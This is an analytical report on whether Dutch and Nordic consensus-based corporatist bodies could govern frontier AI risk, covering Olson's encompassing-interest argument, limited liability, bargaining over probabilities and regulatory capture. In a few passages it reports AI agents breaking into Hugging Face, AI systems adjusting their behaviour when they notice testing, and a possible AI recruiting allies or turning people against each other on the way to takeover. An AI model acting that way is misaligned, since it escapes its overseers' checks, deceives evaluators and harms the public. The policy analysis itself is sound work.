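# Can consensus-based corporatist governance manage frontier AI risk?

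## What is corporatist governance, and what does frontier AI risk demand of a regulator?

In corporatist governance, the state routinely negotiates public policy with a few recognised organisations of employers and workers, and relies on them to help carry out what they have agreed. Political scientists call these organisations the social partners, and call a body or negotiation tripartite when the state, employers and unions all take part. Some bodies also include independent experts. The Netherlands and the Nordic countries have governed much of working life this way for most of the past century.

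Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers fear that such models could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm so large that nobody could compensate for it or learn from it by trial and error. Corporatist bodies developed to deal with wages, working hours and pensions, where mistakes are common, visible and mostly repairable. Whether their method could also manage catastrophic risk depends on how the method works and what regulating that risk requires.

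### Schmitter's definition

Most scholars still start from the definition of corporatism that the political scientist Philippe Schmitter gave in *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974). He describes a system with a small number of organisations, arranged in a hierarchy and divided by economic function, so one might represent industrial employers and another farmers. Each is the only organisation in its field, and membership is compulsory in law or in practice. The state creates, recognises or licenses these organisations. It grants each a "representational monopoly", and in exchange the organisation accepts limits on how it chooses its leaders and what it demands.

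Schmitter meant this as an ideal type, which no country need match in full. The Netherlands does not, because union membership is voluntary and workers can choose among three national confederations. But it does have the exchange, which is the part that matters most for regulation.

The usual alternative to corporatism is pluralism, or ordinary lobbying. Under pluralism, many voluntary organisations compete with one another, and the state licenses none of them. A company that dislikes its trade association's position can hire its own lobbyists. A corporatist association that signs an agreement with the government has to get its members to go along with it, whereas a lobby has no obligations after making its request.

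Schmitter saw it as a problem that his definition was broad enough to cover both Sweden and the Portuguese dictatorship. He therefore distinguished societal corporatism, in which organisations develop independently and become too important for the state to ignore, from state corporatism, in which a government creates the organisations and keeps them dependent. He classed Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark as societal, and Portugal, Spain, Brazil and Fascist Italy as state corporatist. Streeck et al. (2005), in *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism*, add that in the democratic version, organisations may govern some of their own affairs provided they accept the primacy of parliament. Only this democratic version is a serious candidate for governing AI in Europe.

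Corporatism also differs from open multi-stakeholder consultation, in which a government invites comments from companies, campaign groups, academics and others, then decides for itself. Participants have no guaranteed seat and do not promise to make anyone comply. The distinction is less clear in practice. The main Dutch council counts the 2013 Energy Agreement among its own activities, although 47 parties signed it, and more than 100 parties made the later Climate Agreement.

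### The Dutch system

That council is the Social and Economic Council (Sociaal-Economische Raad, or SER), which parliament set up by law in 1950. The SER's brochure *The Social and Economic Council of the Netherlands* traces the council to the post-war belief that the state had to take more responsibility for growth and employment, and could do so only with employers and workers permanently involved.

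The SER has 36 members. Three employers' organisations fill 12 seats, three union confederations fill 12, and the Crown appoints 12 members on the cabinet's recommendation. Most of the Crown-appointed members are professors of economics, law or social science, and the group includes representatives of the central bank and the government's economic forecasting bureau. They serve the public interest and mediate when the other two groups disagree, and one of them chairs the council. Ministers have no seats, though their officials may observe. This makes the SER a slightly unusual tripartite body, because its third party consists of experts chosen by the government rather than the government itself.

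An SER opinion usually begins with a request from a minister or parliament. The executive board gives the request to a committee, which drafts a text over several meetings. The employers' organisations and unions then consult their members on the draft, and the committee uses the responses to revise it into a version it hopes everybody can accept. The full council debates and adopts the result in public. Consumer, patient and environmental groups can join the committees, but they hold no council seats.

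The cabinet does not have to follow the advice, but by convention it replies within three months. A unanimous opinion is hard to ignore because it signals that both business and labour will tolerate the policy. Eurofound's *Working life country profile for The Netherlands*, from the EU agency that studies working conditions, credits SER consultations with laying the groundwork for laws on flexible work and working time. But when the social partners disagree, the method gives a government little to use. In 2017, for example, their talks stalled over dismissal rights, pensions and sick pay.

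The council advises on much more than pay. It covered farming and transport in the 1950s, later climate and healthcare, and more recently AI. It also has administrative duties, such as helping to enforce the law on works councils, the elected staff bodies that Dutch firms above a certain size must have. Businesses pay for the council's work, about €21 million a year, through contributions to an unemployment fund.

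The Labour Foundation, a private body that the employers' and union federations founded in May 1945, works alongside the SER. It has no independent experts and no statutory role. Its members use it to agree on recommendations for the people who negotiate collective agreements, and sometimes to make a deal with the government.

The Foundation produced the best-known Dutch bargain, the Wassenaar agreement, on 24 November 1982, during a recession. The unions accepted wage restraint, and in return employers agreed to spread work over more people through shorter hours, part-time jobs and early retirement. Langenberg and van der Zwan judge in *Wassenaar Agreement marks turning point for labour market* that it had a huge impact. Negotiated wages had risen by between 5 and 15 percent a year in the 1970s, but over the next quarter-century no annual rise went above 5 percent. By 2006 the employed labour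 force had grown by 2.5 million. The International Institute of Social History's *Polder Model* is much less favourable, reporting that real wages fell by a further 4 percent, many of the new jobs were part-time and badly paid, and unemployment hardly changed.

Neither account isolates the effect of the agreement. The economy began to recover the following year, and working hours were already falling before anyone signed. But Wassenaar illustrates the circumstances that suit the method. The recession was already hurting both sides, and each controlled something the other wanted.

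Dutch unions now represent far fewer people than they did then. In *More young people joining unions after years of decline*, Statistics Netherlands reports just over 1.4 million union members in March 2025, the lowest number since 1962. Collective agreements still cover nearly three-quarters of employees, largely because an employer who signs one must apply it to members and non-members alike. Eurofound reports that falling membership has started a debate about how representative the SER is.

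### The Nordic system

Nordic corporatism began as a truce between employers and unions. Around 1900 employers answered strikes with lockouts and replacement workers, and as late as 1931 Swedish troops killed five people during a dispute at Ådalen. According to nordics.info's *Employer federations in the Nordics*, such events pushed the two sides towards basic agreements, in which they accepted each other as legitimate and set procedures for resolving disputes. Danish employers and unions reached theirs in 1899, the Norwegians in 1935, the Swedes at Saltsjöbaden in 1938 and the Finns in 1944, although Finland did not have a stable system until the late 1960s.

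Neither side in these deals wanted the government to write the rules, and by agreeing they kept it from doing so. Kjellberg (2023), in *The Nordic Model of Industrial Relations*, finds that the same threat of state regulation lay behind both the Saltsjöbaden agreement and the Swedish manufacturing agreement of 1997. Self-regulation of this sort thus depends partly on a credible threat that the state will impose rules if the parties fail to agree on adequate ones.

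None of the four countries has a statutory minimum wage. They differ in how much the government intervenes in wage disputes. Swedish governments only mediate, while Danish governments have turned mediators' proposals into law and Norwegian governments can order compulsory arbitration, as they did in an oil strike in 2012.

The organisations can make such agreements stick because so many people belong to them. Kjellberg's figures for the Nordic countries, set beside Dutch ones from Eurofound, show how much that varies:

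| Country | Employees in a union | Employees whose employer is in an association | Employees under a collective agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 70% (2021) | 87% (2021) | 88% (2021) |
| Denmark | 63% (2019) | 68% (2018) | 82% (2018) |
| Finland | 59% (2019) | 69% (2018) | 89% (2017) |
| Norway | 50% (2021) | 80% (2019) | 65% (2021) |
| Netherlands | just under 13% (2021) | 85% (2018) | about 73% |

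National averages flatter the private sector, where AI companies operate. In Norway only 37 percent of private employees belonged to a union in 2020.

The habit of negotiation spread from the labour market into lawmaking. nordics.info's *Corporatism and the Nordic countries* explains that commissions used to prepare most important decisions, above all in Sweden. Employers' organisations and unions sat on many of these commissions, and governments sent proposals to organisations for comment. The organisations' representatives also sat on the lay boards and advisory councils that helped run public agencies. In a few areas, such as farm subsidies, the state handed administration entirely to the organisations.

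Norway has kept a particularly full set of these bodies. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion's *Tripartite Cooperation in the Labour Sector*, the four largest employee organisations and the four largest employer organisations meet the government in a Contact Committee. The prime minister chairs the committee, which dates from the 1960s. A separate council under the labour minister deals with pensions, labour-market crime and the undercutting of wages and conditions. The organisations can put subjects on the agenda and comment on draft rules, but their role is advisory. Denmark relies more on negotiations over particular problems. The Danish Ministry of Finance's fact sheet *Hvad er trepartsforhandlinger?* ("What are tripartite negotiations?", 2023) gives labour shortages and Covid-19 as examples.

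Formal representation has shrunk since its high point between the 1930s and the 1970s, and organisations now partly compensate through informal contact with members of parliament. Schmitter and Grote (1997) noted in *The Corporatist Sisyphus* that corporatism declined through the 1980s but returned in the 1990s, just as many observers had written it off.

### The independent regulator

The main alternative to this method is an independent regulator, a public body with legal powers over an industry. The law shields it from both the industry and day-to-day ministerial orders. Parliament sets the mandate, and the regulator's own officials decide whether a particular plant may open or aircraft may fly. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts away from the public's interest and towards the regulated industry's. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator that depends on companies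 for information may come to see problems as they do.

A regulator's order has the force of statute, whereas a SER opinion relies on the consent behind it, and a company that ignores the opinion faces only political consequences. Consensus bodies and regulators can also work together. Norway's Labour Inspection Authority has a council, chaired by the authority's director, where unions and employers discuss new regulations and inspection campaigns.

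### What frontier AI risk asks of either

Institutions learn from repeated experience, and frontier AI offers little of it. The negotiators at Wassenaar had a decade of wage figures to work from, and Norway has a standing tripartite committee that does the calculations for each wage round. Nobody has comparable data on the loss of control over an AI system. A regulator has to reason from tests, theory and incidents such as the one in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. It must also be willing to impose costs on companies before the harm it fears has ever happened.

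The harm from frontier AI might also be permanent. Dutch policymakers agreed in 1982 to redistribute work, but eventually dropped the policy because an ageing population had turned a shortage of jobs into a shortage of workers. Wage policy can be corrected in this way. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and formerly led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" when he joined the board of OpenAI's parent foundation in September 2026 (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). If he is right about the irreversibility, somebody needs the authority to stop a system on incomplete evidence, which an advisory body lacks.

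Many of the potential victims live abroad or have yet to be born. The SER's official goal is prosperity "here and now, in the future and elsewhere", and it has a youth platform that may issue its own opinions. Yet two-thirds of its seats belong to organisations representing people who work or do business in the Netherlands today. Only the Crown-appointed members have the task of serving the public interest, and they too follow a Dutch idea of it. An independent regulator also has a national mandate, though a legislature could add a duty to people abroad and future generations.

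A few companies also hold most of the relevant knowledge. In a dispute over working hours, unions and employers both have first-hand knowledge of the workplace, which the SER presents as one of its strengths. Union officials and typical members of an employers' federation have no such experience of how a laboratory trains a frontier model. Even the laboratory's own evidence may mislead. Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems can notice that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to suit (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). So a regulator needs access to the models and people who can judge the tests, not just a place in the negotiations and a copy of the company's report.

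In the same lectures, Christiano also raised the possibility that an AI system working against human control could recruit allies or set people with conflicting goals against one another. A corporatist council deliberately brings together groups with conflicting interests. This might make such interference easier to spot, because the parties know each other and meet regularly, or it might give the system more disagreements to exploit, and there are no cases from which to judge.

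A frontier AI regulator also needs to act quickly. A SER opinion passes through a committee, a round of consultation with members, a second committee stage and a public meeting, after which the cabinet may take three months to reply. Christiano described the field's direction as "extremely alarming over the last three to six months", so an opinion could be out of date before the government had answered it. Corporatist systems have quicker procedures for emergencies. In the Norwegian Government's declaration on tripartite cooperation in national crises (*Erklæring om trepartssamarbeid ved nasjonale kriser*), the parties agree to use their existing meeting places where possible. The government undertakes to involve the other parties as far as it can, which implies that in some crises it will have to act alone.

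### How improbable is it?

People often describe AI catastrophe as a low-probability, high-impact risk. The high impact is less controversial than the low probability. Christiano opened his Toronto lectures by declaring a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge on Earth, and that no human, however powerful, could stop them (Wells, 2026). He put the chance of this over the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

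Another, larger estimate concerns what AI systems could do rather than what they will do. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. His estimate assumes that nobody slows development down, so regulation could change the odds.

Other forecasters have given far lower probabilities. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster, a person with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist gave about 3 percent. These forecasts are four years old, which is a serious weakness in this field, and extinction is a narrower event than takeover, so they do not directly contradict Christiano's. Still, the specialists' median figure for the rest of the century is lower than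 his for the next twelve months. There is no record of past cases to show whose forecasts are better calibrated.

The disagreement affects what we should want from an institution. If Christiano is roughly right, corporatist governance must be able to produce binding limits within months, and its slow search for consent is a serious handicap. If the superforecasters are closer to the truth, the difficulty is keeping employers, unions and ministers attentive for decades to something that will probably never happen.

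## Would negotiators take account of a rare disaster?

The economist Mancur Olson gave the main theoretical reason to expect corporatist organisations to behave responsibly. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that very large organisations restrain their demands because their own members would suffer much of the resulting harm. This argument works fairly well for wages, but less well for a disaster that would mostly hurt people whom no negotiator represents.

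### Olson's argument

An interest group can enrich its members by helping the whole economy grow, or by winning them a bigger share of it through a subsidy, a tariff or a monopoly price. Most groups try to win a bigger share. In *Why both the right and the left have failed*, a summary of his book in the magazine *Resources*, Olson compares these groups to wrestlers in a china shop, who break more than they carry off.

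Olson (1986), in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms*, explains the reason with two cases. If a group's members receive 1 percent of national income, they bear about one cent of every euro the country loses through the group's demands, so they come out ahead until the national loss reaches 100 times what they win. If they receive half of national income, they bear half of the loss and come out ahead only when the country loses less than twice what they win. Olson calls the second kind of organisation encompassing. In general, a group with a share *s* of national income has a reason to stop once the national loss reaches 1/*s* times its own gain.

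Olson's measure is the members' share of the country's earning capacity, and he corrects a critic who thought he meant their number. Dutch unions are hard to judge by this measure. Their relatively few members would bear only a small part of a national loss, but a union that really negotiates for everyone covered by its collective agreements has a much larger stake.

Olson thought that any logical case for preferring corporatism to ordinary lobbying rested on this idea. But he doubted that encompassing organisations would stay encompassing. A national union federation wants high incomes for all workers, but its car workers gain from an unusually high wage in the car industry even if everyone else loses. Federation leaders need the support of branches like the car workers' to win office, so those branches can extract promises from them. Olson cites the economist Assar Lindbeck's example of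 Sweden's main union federation, which supported bailouts for shipbuilders that did not benefit Swedish workers as a whole.

An employers' federation would face the same pressure over AI. Its members as a group might lose heavily from a disaster, but a few technology companies would make most of the profit from a new model and would care far more than other members about the federation's position on it. Statistical comparisons between countries can show whether encompassing organisations restrain themselves on average, but even an organisation that restrained itself exactly as Olson describes would not take account of some victims.

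### A worked example

Olson's fraction has national income as its denominator, so it leaves out losses abroad. An organisation that represented every resident of the Netherlands would bear all of a Dutch loss but none of a Belgian one. Discounting also gives little weight to future people's losses. A negotiator who discounts losses by 4 percent a year counts a euro lost a century from now as about two cents.

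Many living residents have no organisation either. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, observes that the unemployed are not organised anywhere, and that most consumers, taxpayers and poor people do not belong to any organisation that acts for them. A few large parties can keep bargaining until they reach the result that is best for them as a group. More skilful negotiators would therefore reach that result more reliably, without giving outsiders any more weight.

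An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the parties to a national negotiation would gain €17 billion by going ahead with a new AI model, but the model also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing €50 trillion, roughly half the world's annual economic output. Multiplying the probability by the size of the loss gives an expected loss of €50 billion.

If 1 percent of the damage would fall on the negotiators' own country, and they count all of that share, their expected loss is €0.5 billion. They weigh this against a gain of €17 billion and agree to proceed, although the world as a whole has an expected net loss of €33 billion.

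The negotiators would refuse only if the probability exceeded 17 ÷ 500, or 3.4 percent. A body that counted all the harm would refuse above 17 ÷ 50,000, or 0.034 percent. The limits differ by a factor of 100, the same factor Olson found for a group with 1 percent of national income. A country with 1 percent of the world economy, about the Dutch share, treats the world as a narrow lobby treats its country.

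The same problem discourages a small country from paying for safety research that would protect everyone, because the country would bear the whole cost and receive about 1 percent of the benefit. Olson uses this reasoning in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* to explain why large populations do not provide public order voluntarily. Each person in a population of a million would get only about a millionth of the gain.

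The example leaves out any benefit to people outside the negotiation. If the model also brought foreigners more than €33 billion in benefits, for instance through better medicines, going ahead would be the right decision. But the negotiators would have made it by luck, because they considered neither the foreign gains nor the foreign losses.

It also includes only monetary losses, so it understates what a country could lose in a disaster that might kill everyone. Suppose that Dutch negotiators valued each of the country's 18 million lives at €3 million. They would then count the death of the whole population as a loss of €54 trillion, and would refuse to proceed if its probability were above about 0.03 percent, even if they cared about no one abroad. Olson's gap is therefore widest for disasters that would mostly strike other countries, such as an attack on foreign power grids by a model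 developed at home. National self-interest would be enough to make negotiators guard against human extinction, provided that they believed the probability and cared about the years in which it might happen.

### What a company stands to lose

The risk of ruin gives the company a reason to prevent a disaster, but limited liability weakens this incentive. Shareholders can lose what they invested but owe nothing more, so victims can claim only the company's assets and insurance. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders.

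The legal economist Steven Shavell explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 as though it would cost $30,000. He also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

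In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident would cause a loss *L*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A company that cares only about its average result, and whose assets *A* are smaller than *L*, will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. If a company is worth €1 trillion and the possible loss is €50 trillion, it will stop adding precautions when another euro of care would reduce its own expected loss by one euro, even though that euro would reduce the world's expected loss by €50.

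In the worked example, this company counts at most €1 billion of the expected €50 billion. The table compares it with the other two decision-makers, assuming that whoever decides receives the full €17 billion.

| Who decides | Loss they would bear | Expected loss they count | Probability above which they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body that counts all harm | €50 trillion | €50 billion | 0.034% |
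| A company worth €1 trillion | at most €1 trillion | at most €1 billion | 1.7% |
| Negotiators for one country | €500 billion | €0.5 billion | 3.4% |

On these numbers, the company is more cautious than the national negotiators because it could lose twice as much as their country could. Giving a small country's negotiators authority over a very large foreign company would not necessarily make anyone more careful.

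A company of this size is realistic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it was unprofitable under standard accounting rules, owed $6.2 billion and had committed to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure. The market value roughly measures what shareholders could lose, and hence their reason to be careful, but it overstates what victims could collect, because it consists largely of hopes for future profit that would vanish after a disaster.

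Anthropic's prospectus tells prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But when it discusses the possibility of its models developing too fast for adequate safety measures, the consequences it lists are safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to the company's reputation and business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else. This doesn't prove that Anthropic is indifferent to those risks, since the law requires a prospectus to describe the risks to shareholders, but it does illustrate that the losses a company has to count are its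 shareholders'.

In principle, insurance can correct the problem if the insurer can see how careful a company is and charges careless companies more. Shavell shows that a fully insured company then takes the right amount of care. If the insurer can't see how careful the company is, insurance makes the company less careful. A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy full coverage. For the person with $30,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

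Governments can make insurance compulsory or require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that such rules may exclude parties with few assets from activities they ought to be allowed to pursue. For frontier AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks with a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

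Even a well-designed scheme would reach its limit long before €50 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself warned investors that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. Insurers are also withdrawing from AI risks, according to Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

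Negotiation might help more with the legal standard of care. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the required care owes nothing if an accident happens. Shavell finds that this gives a stronger incentive than making companies pay for every accident, and that it can work even when a company's assets fall somewhat short of the possible loss. But a court can apply the rule only if it knows what adequate care is, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI. Unions, employers and experts could help write the standard, although parties who count 1 percent of the harm would be tempted to set it too low.

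### Bargaining over a probability

Everyone in the worked example accepts the figure of 1 in 1,000. Real negotiators would argue about it, and that argument is harder to settle than one about pay.

When a union asks for a 5 percent rise and employers offer 3, both sides know what 4 percent would mean, and they can settle on it without agreeing about any fact. But an estimate of a disaster's probability is a claim about the world, and choosing a figure halfway between two delegations' estimates does not change the danger.

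Suppose the union's expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and the company's expert puts it at 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which implies an expected loss of about €250 billion. The geometric average, which treats "ten times too high" and "ten times too low" as equal errors, is 1 in 1,000, which implies an expected loss of €50 billion. The negotiators could defend either average as a fair compromise, even though one gives an expected loss five times the other and neither adds any evidence to what the two experts already had.

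Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration. If the company knows that the negotiators will use the geometric average, it can open with an estimate of 1 in a million. The compromise then falls to 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to €5 billion, so even a body counting all harm would let the model go ahead. The ordinary average favours the union, which can raise the result substantially by opening with a higher probability.

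Averaging forecasts is often sensible when the forecasters have different information and say what they believe, because some of their errors cancel out. But negotiators have a reason not to say what they believe. People who think the technology is too dangerous to build are also less likely to be at the negotiation, because they are less likely to run a company that builds it. Trout lists overconfidence and availability bias (judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind) among the weaknesses of a young industry with many venture-backed companies.

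Negotiators learn of mistakes about wages within a few years, because companies lose customers or workers leave for better pay. Mistakes about rare disasters take much longer to discover. After ten years without a disaster, an observer who initially thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. Near misses and safety tests can provide more evidence, but the parties may also disagree about what those mean.

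A standard way for people with different beliefs to strike a deal is to make payment depend on what happens. A builder who is sure of finishing on time can accept a heavy penalty for lateness. Likewise, a company that believes a disaster is almost impossible should be happy to promise enormous compensation if one occurs. But this runs into the judgment-proof problem again, because the company can't lose more than it owns, however much it promises. After the worst disasters, there might also be no court to enforce the promise and nobody to pay. The parties can still attach consequences to smaller events, for example by agreeing that a company must stop if its model fails a particular test.

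Perhaps more worryingly, negotiators who counted only their country's financial losses could avoid the argument, because their limit would be 3.4 percent and both experts' estimates are below it. They would approve the model whichever expert they believed, and would have little reason to pay for better evidence.

### Might they be wiser than the arithmetic?

The calculation assumes that negotiators care only about their own side, which is unfair to many of them. Union members have children, and some care strongly about people abroad. The Crown-appointed members of the Social and Economic Council have no constituency to please. They could refuse to support an opinion that ignored foreign victims, which would at least prevent the cabinet from receiving a unanimous opinion.

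In the worked example, negotiators would oppose the model if they gave a euro lost abroad at least a third of the weight of a euro lost at home. That is a lot to ask of people Dutch organisations have sent to defend Dutch interests. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, they would only need to count a euro lost abroad as about two and a half cents lost at home. Modest concern for people abroad can therefore prevent the worst decisions, but not all bad ones.

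Another reply is that corporatist negotiators meet repeatedly. A party that hides a danger this year may lose the others' trust next year, and organisations can wait longer for a reward than their leaders can. Suppose each year brings a new model with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster. An official who serves for four years has a 0.4 percent chance of seeing one, and could sensibly leave the problem to a successor. The council has existed for 76 years. Over another 76, the chance is about 7 percent, which an institution planning that far ahead would take seriously.

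It is less clear that repeated dealing makes anyone think on that scale. It works through punishment, and the other parties can punish only a deception they discover. In pay negotiations, they usually discover it in time for the next round. A company that understated a small risk of catastrophe would probably look honest for decades, and if the catastrophe came, there might be no next round in which to punish it.

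The deepest objection is to using expected value at all. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can defend one probability over another, so multiplying a guess by €50 trillion gives a number that looks precise but has little basis. Some people would then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that rule, even a negotiator who counted only national losses would refuse the model in the example, however small the risk. But the rule no longer clearly favours refusal if refusal could also end in disaster, perhaps because a less careful developer elsewhere releases a similar model first. Applied strictly, it also makes every decision depend on the worst outcome anyone can describe, however unlikely.

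A more practical approach is to look for measures that are worth their cost across the whole range of risk estimates. Suppose a safeguard costs €1 billion and halves the risk, which one negotiator puts at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100. If they count all the harm, the safeguard is worth €2.5 billion to the first and €250 billion to the second, so both should support it without having to agree on a probability. If they count only 1 percent of the harm, it is worth €25 million to the first and €2.5 billion to the second, and they have to argue about the probability again.

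## How does regulatory capture work, and can a third party at the table prevent it?

The negotiators in the worked example and an independent regulator would both get most of their information about the risk from AI companies, which would have billions of euros at stake in the regulator's conclusions. Both negotiation and independent regulation are therefore open to capture. The best-known remedy is to give an outside group, such as a union, the same information and legal standing as the regulator. Corporatist countries already have strong outside groups, but these may not be the right ones for frontier AI.

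### The routes to capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. In one of his examples, an American quota on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices and was worth about $2.5 billion to the industry. The cost to each of some 200 million Americans was about $25, too little for most people to campaign over. Voters also can't hold a referendum on every such measure, so they elect representatives with wide discretion, and an industry with millions at stake has good reason to lobby those representatives.

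Frontier AI has the same imbalance. In the worked example, a few parties would gain €17 billion from the new model. The expected loss of €50 billion is larger, but divided among eight billion people it comes to about €6 each.

Companies' second advantage is information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the companies for expertise. A company can then mislead a regulator without lying, by choosing which tests to run and which results to share.

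An official who hopes to work for a company later also has a reason not to offend it, while one who used to work there brings useful knowledge and perhaps old loyalties. Even officials with no such ties may start to think like the people they regulate. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this cultural capture and note that officials may not realise it has happened. The corporate lawyer Richard Olney expected something similar in 1892, when he advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. He predicted that the commission would increasingly share the railways' view as it got older.

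### How to recognise it

Scholars have often quoted Olney's letter as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one lawyer expected. They say that proving capture requires an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, and evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. It also requires evidence that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A rule that benefits an industry may also be good for everyone else, so the benefit alone doesn't prove capture.

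Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, companies make regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced. Stigler worried mostly about companies using regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think that recent cases more often involve what they call corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules or their enforcement.

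This test is hard to apply to frontier AI because people disagree about what regulation is for. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the aims a legislature has written into law, but legislatures have passed few laws on frontier AI, and companies helped shape some of those.

### How AI companies influence policy

The most detailed interview study dates from early 2024, when governments had barely begun to regulate general-purpose AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Four of the experts worked at European think tanks, and most of the others worked in American government, research or civil society. The study excluded anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most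 in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

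One expert described companies warning policymakers that regulation could cause America to lose an "AI arms race" with China. Others thought companies' voluntary safety policies were becoming the template for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue about technical details, and compared debating them to debating military strategy using the military's own statistics.

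Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none at all, which fits the idea of corrosive capture. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much policy it changed. The sample was also small and left out the companies' side.

Later work covers more events but doesn't settle how much capture there is. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of 27 tactics in 100 news articles. Researchers had picked 25 articles for relevance, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-picked articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, so the choice of articles greatly affects the result. The two people who read each article initially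 recorded exactly the same tactics for only 21 articles, and settled their differences by discussion.

Birhane and colleagues also count breaches of existing law, such as copyright law, as a tactic of capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, breaking a rule is not in itself capture. The study is more useful as a catalogue of methods, which now include large political donations. It mentions a new American political fund, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among others, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a survey of companies' public positions, reports that several companies wanted federal law to override state AI laws even without an adequate federal replacement.

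### Why cooperation invites capture

Keeping regulators and companies apart would make capture harder, but it would also make regulation worse. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explain why in *Tripartism* (1991), using a game devised by John Scholz. The firm can comply with the rules or evade them. The regulator can be flexible, for instance by accepting a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety, or strict, punishing every technical breach. The payoffs in this example are invented, with the firm's listed first and the regulator's second.

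| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm evades** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The firm gains by evading and the regulator gains by being strict, whatever the other does. If they meet only once, each gets a payoff of 2 when both could have had 4.

If they keep meeting, each can punish the other next time. The four payoffs are *T* (5, for exploiting a cooperative partner), *R* (4, for mutual cooperation), *P* (2, for mutual hostility) and *S* (0, for being exploited). Cooperation can last if the weight each player gives to the next round, which includes the chance that there will be one, is greater than both (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*). Here they are a third and a quarter, so a weight above a third is enough.

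*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) reports that, among 96 Australian regulators, agencies tended to be more cooperative if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and recruited many of them from that industry. A frontier AI regulator would probably have all four features. But regular contact also gives officials and managers time to learn whether the other will do favours, and makes a corrupt bargain worth more to both.

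The 1991 article represents capture as a weight, α, that the regulator gives to the firm's payoff, with 1 − α given to its own. If the firm evades, the regulator's gain from punishing it is α(*P* − *T*) + (1 − α)(*P* − *S*), which equals 2 − 5α in the example. This gain is negative when α is above 0.4, so the regulator then prefers not to punish the firm.

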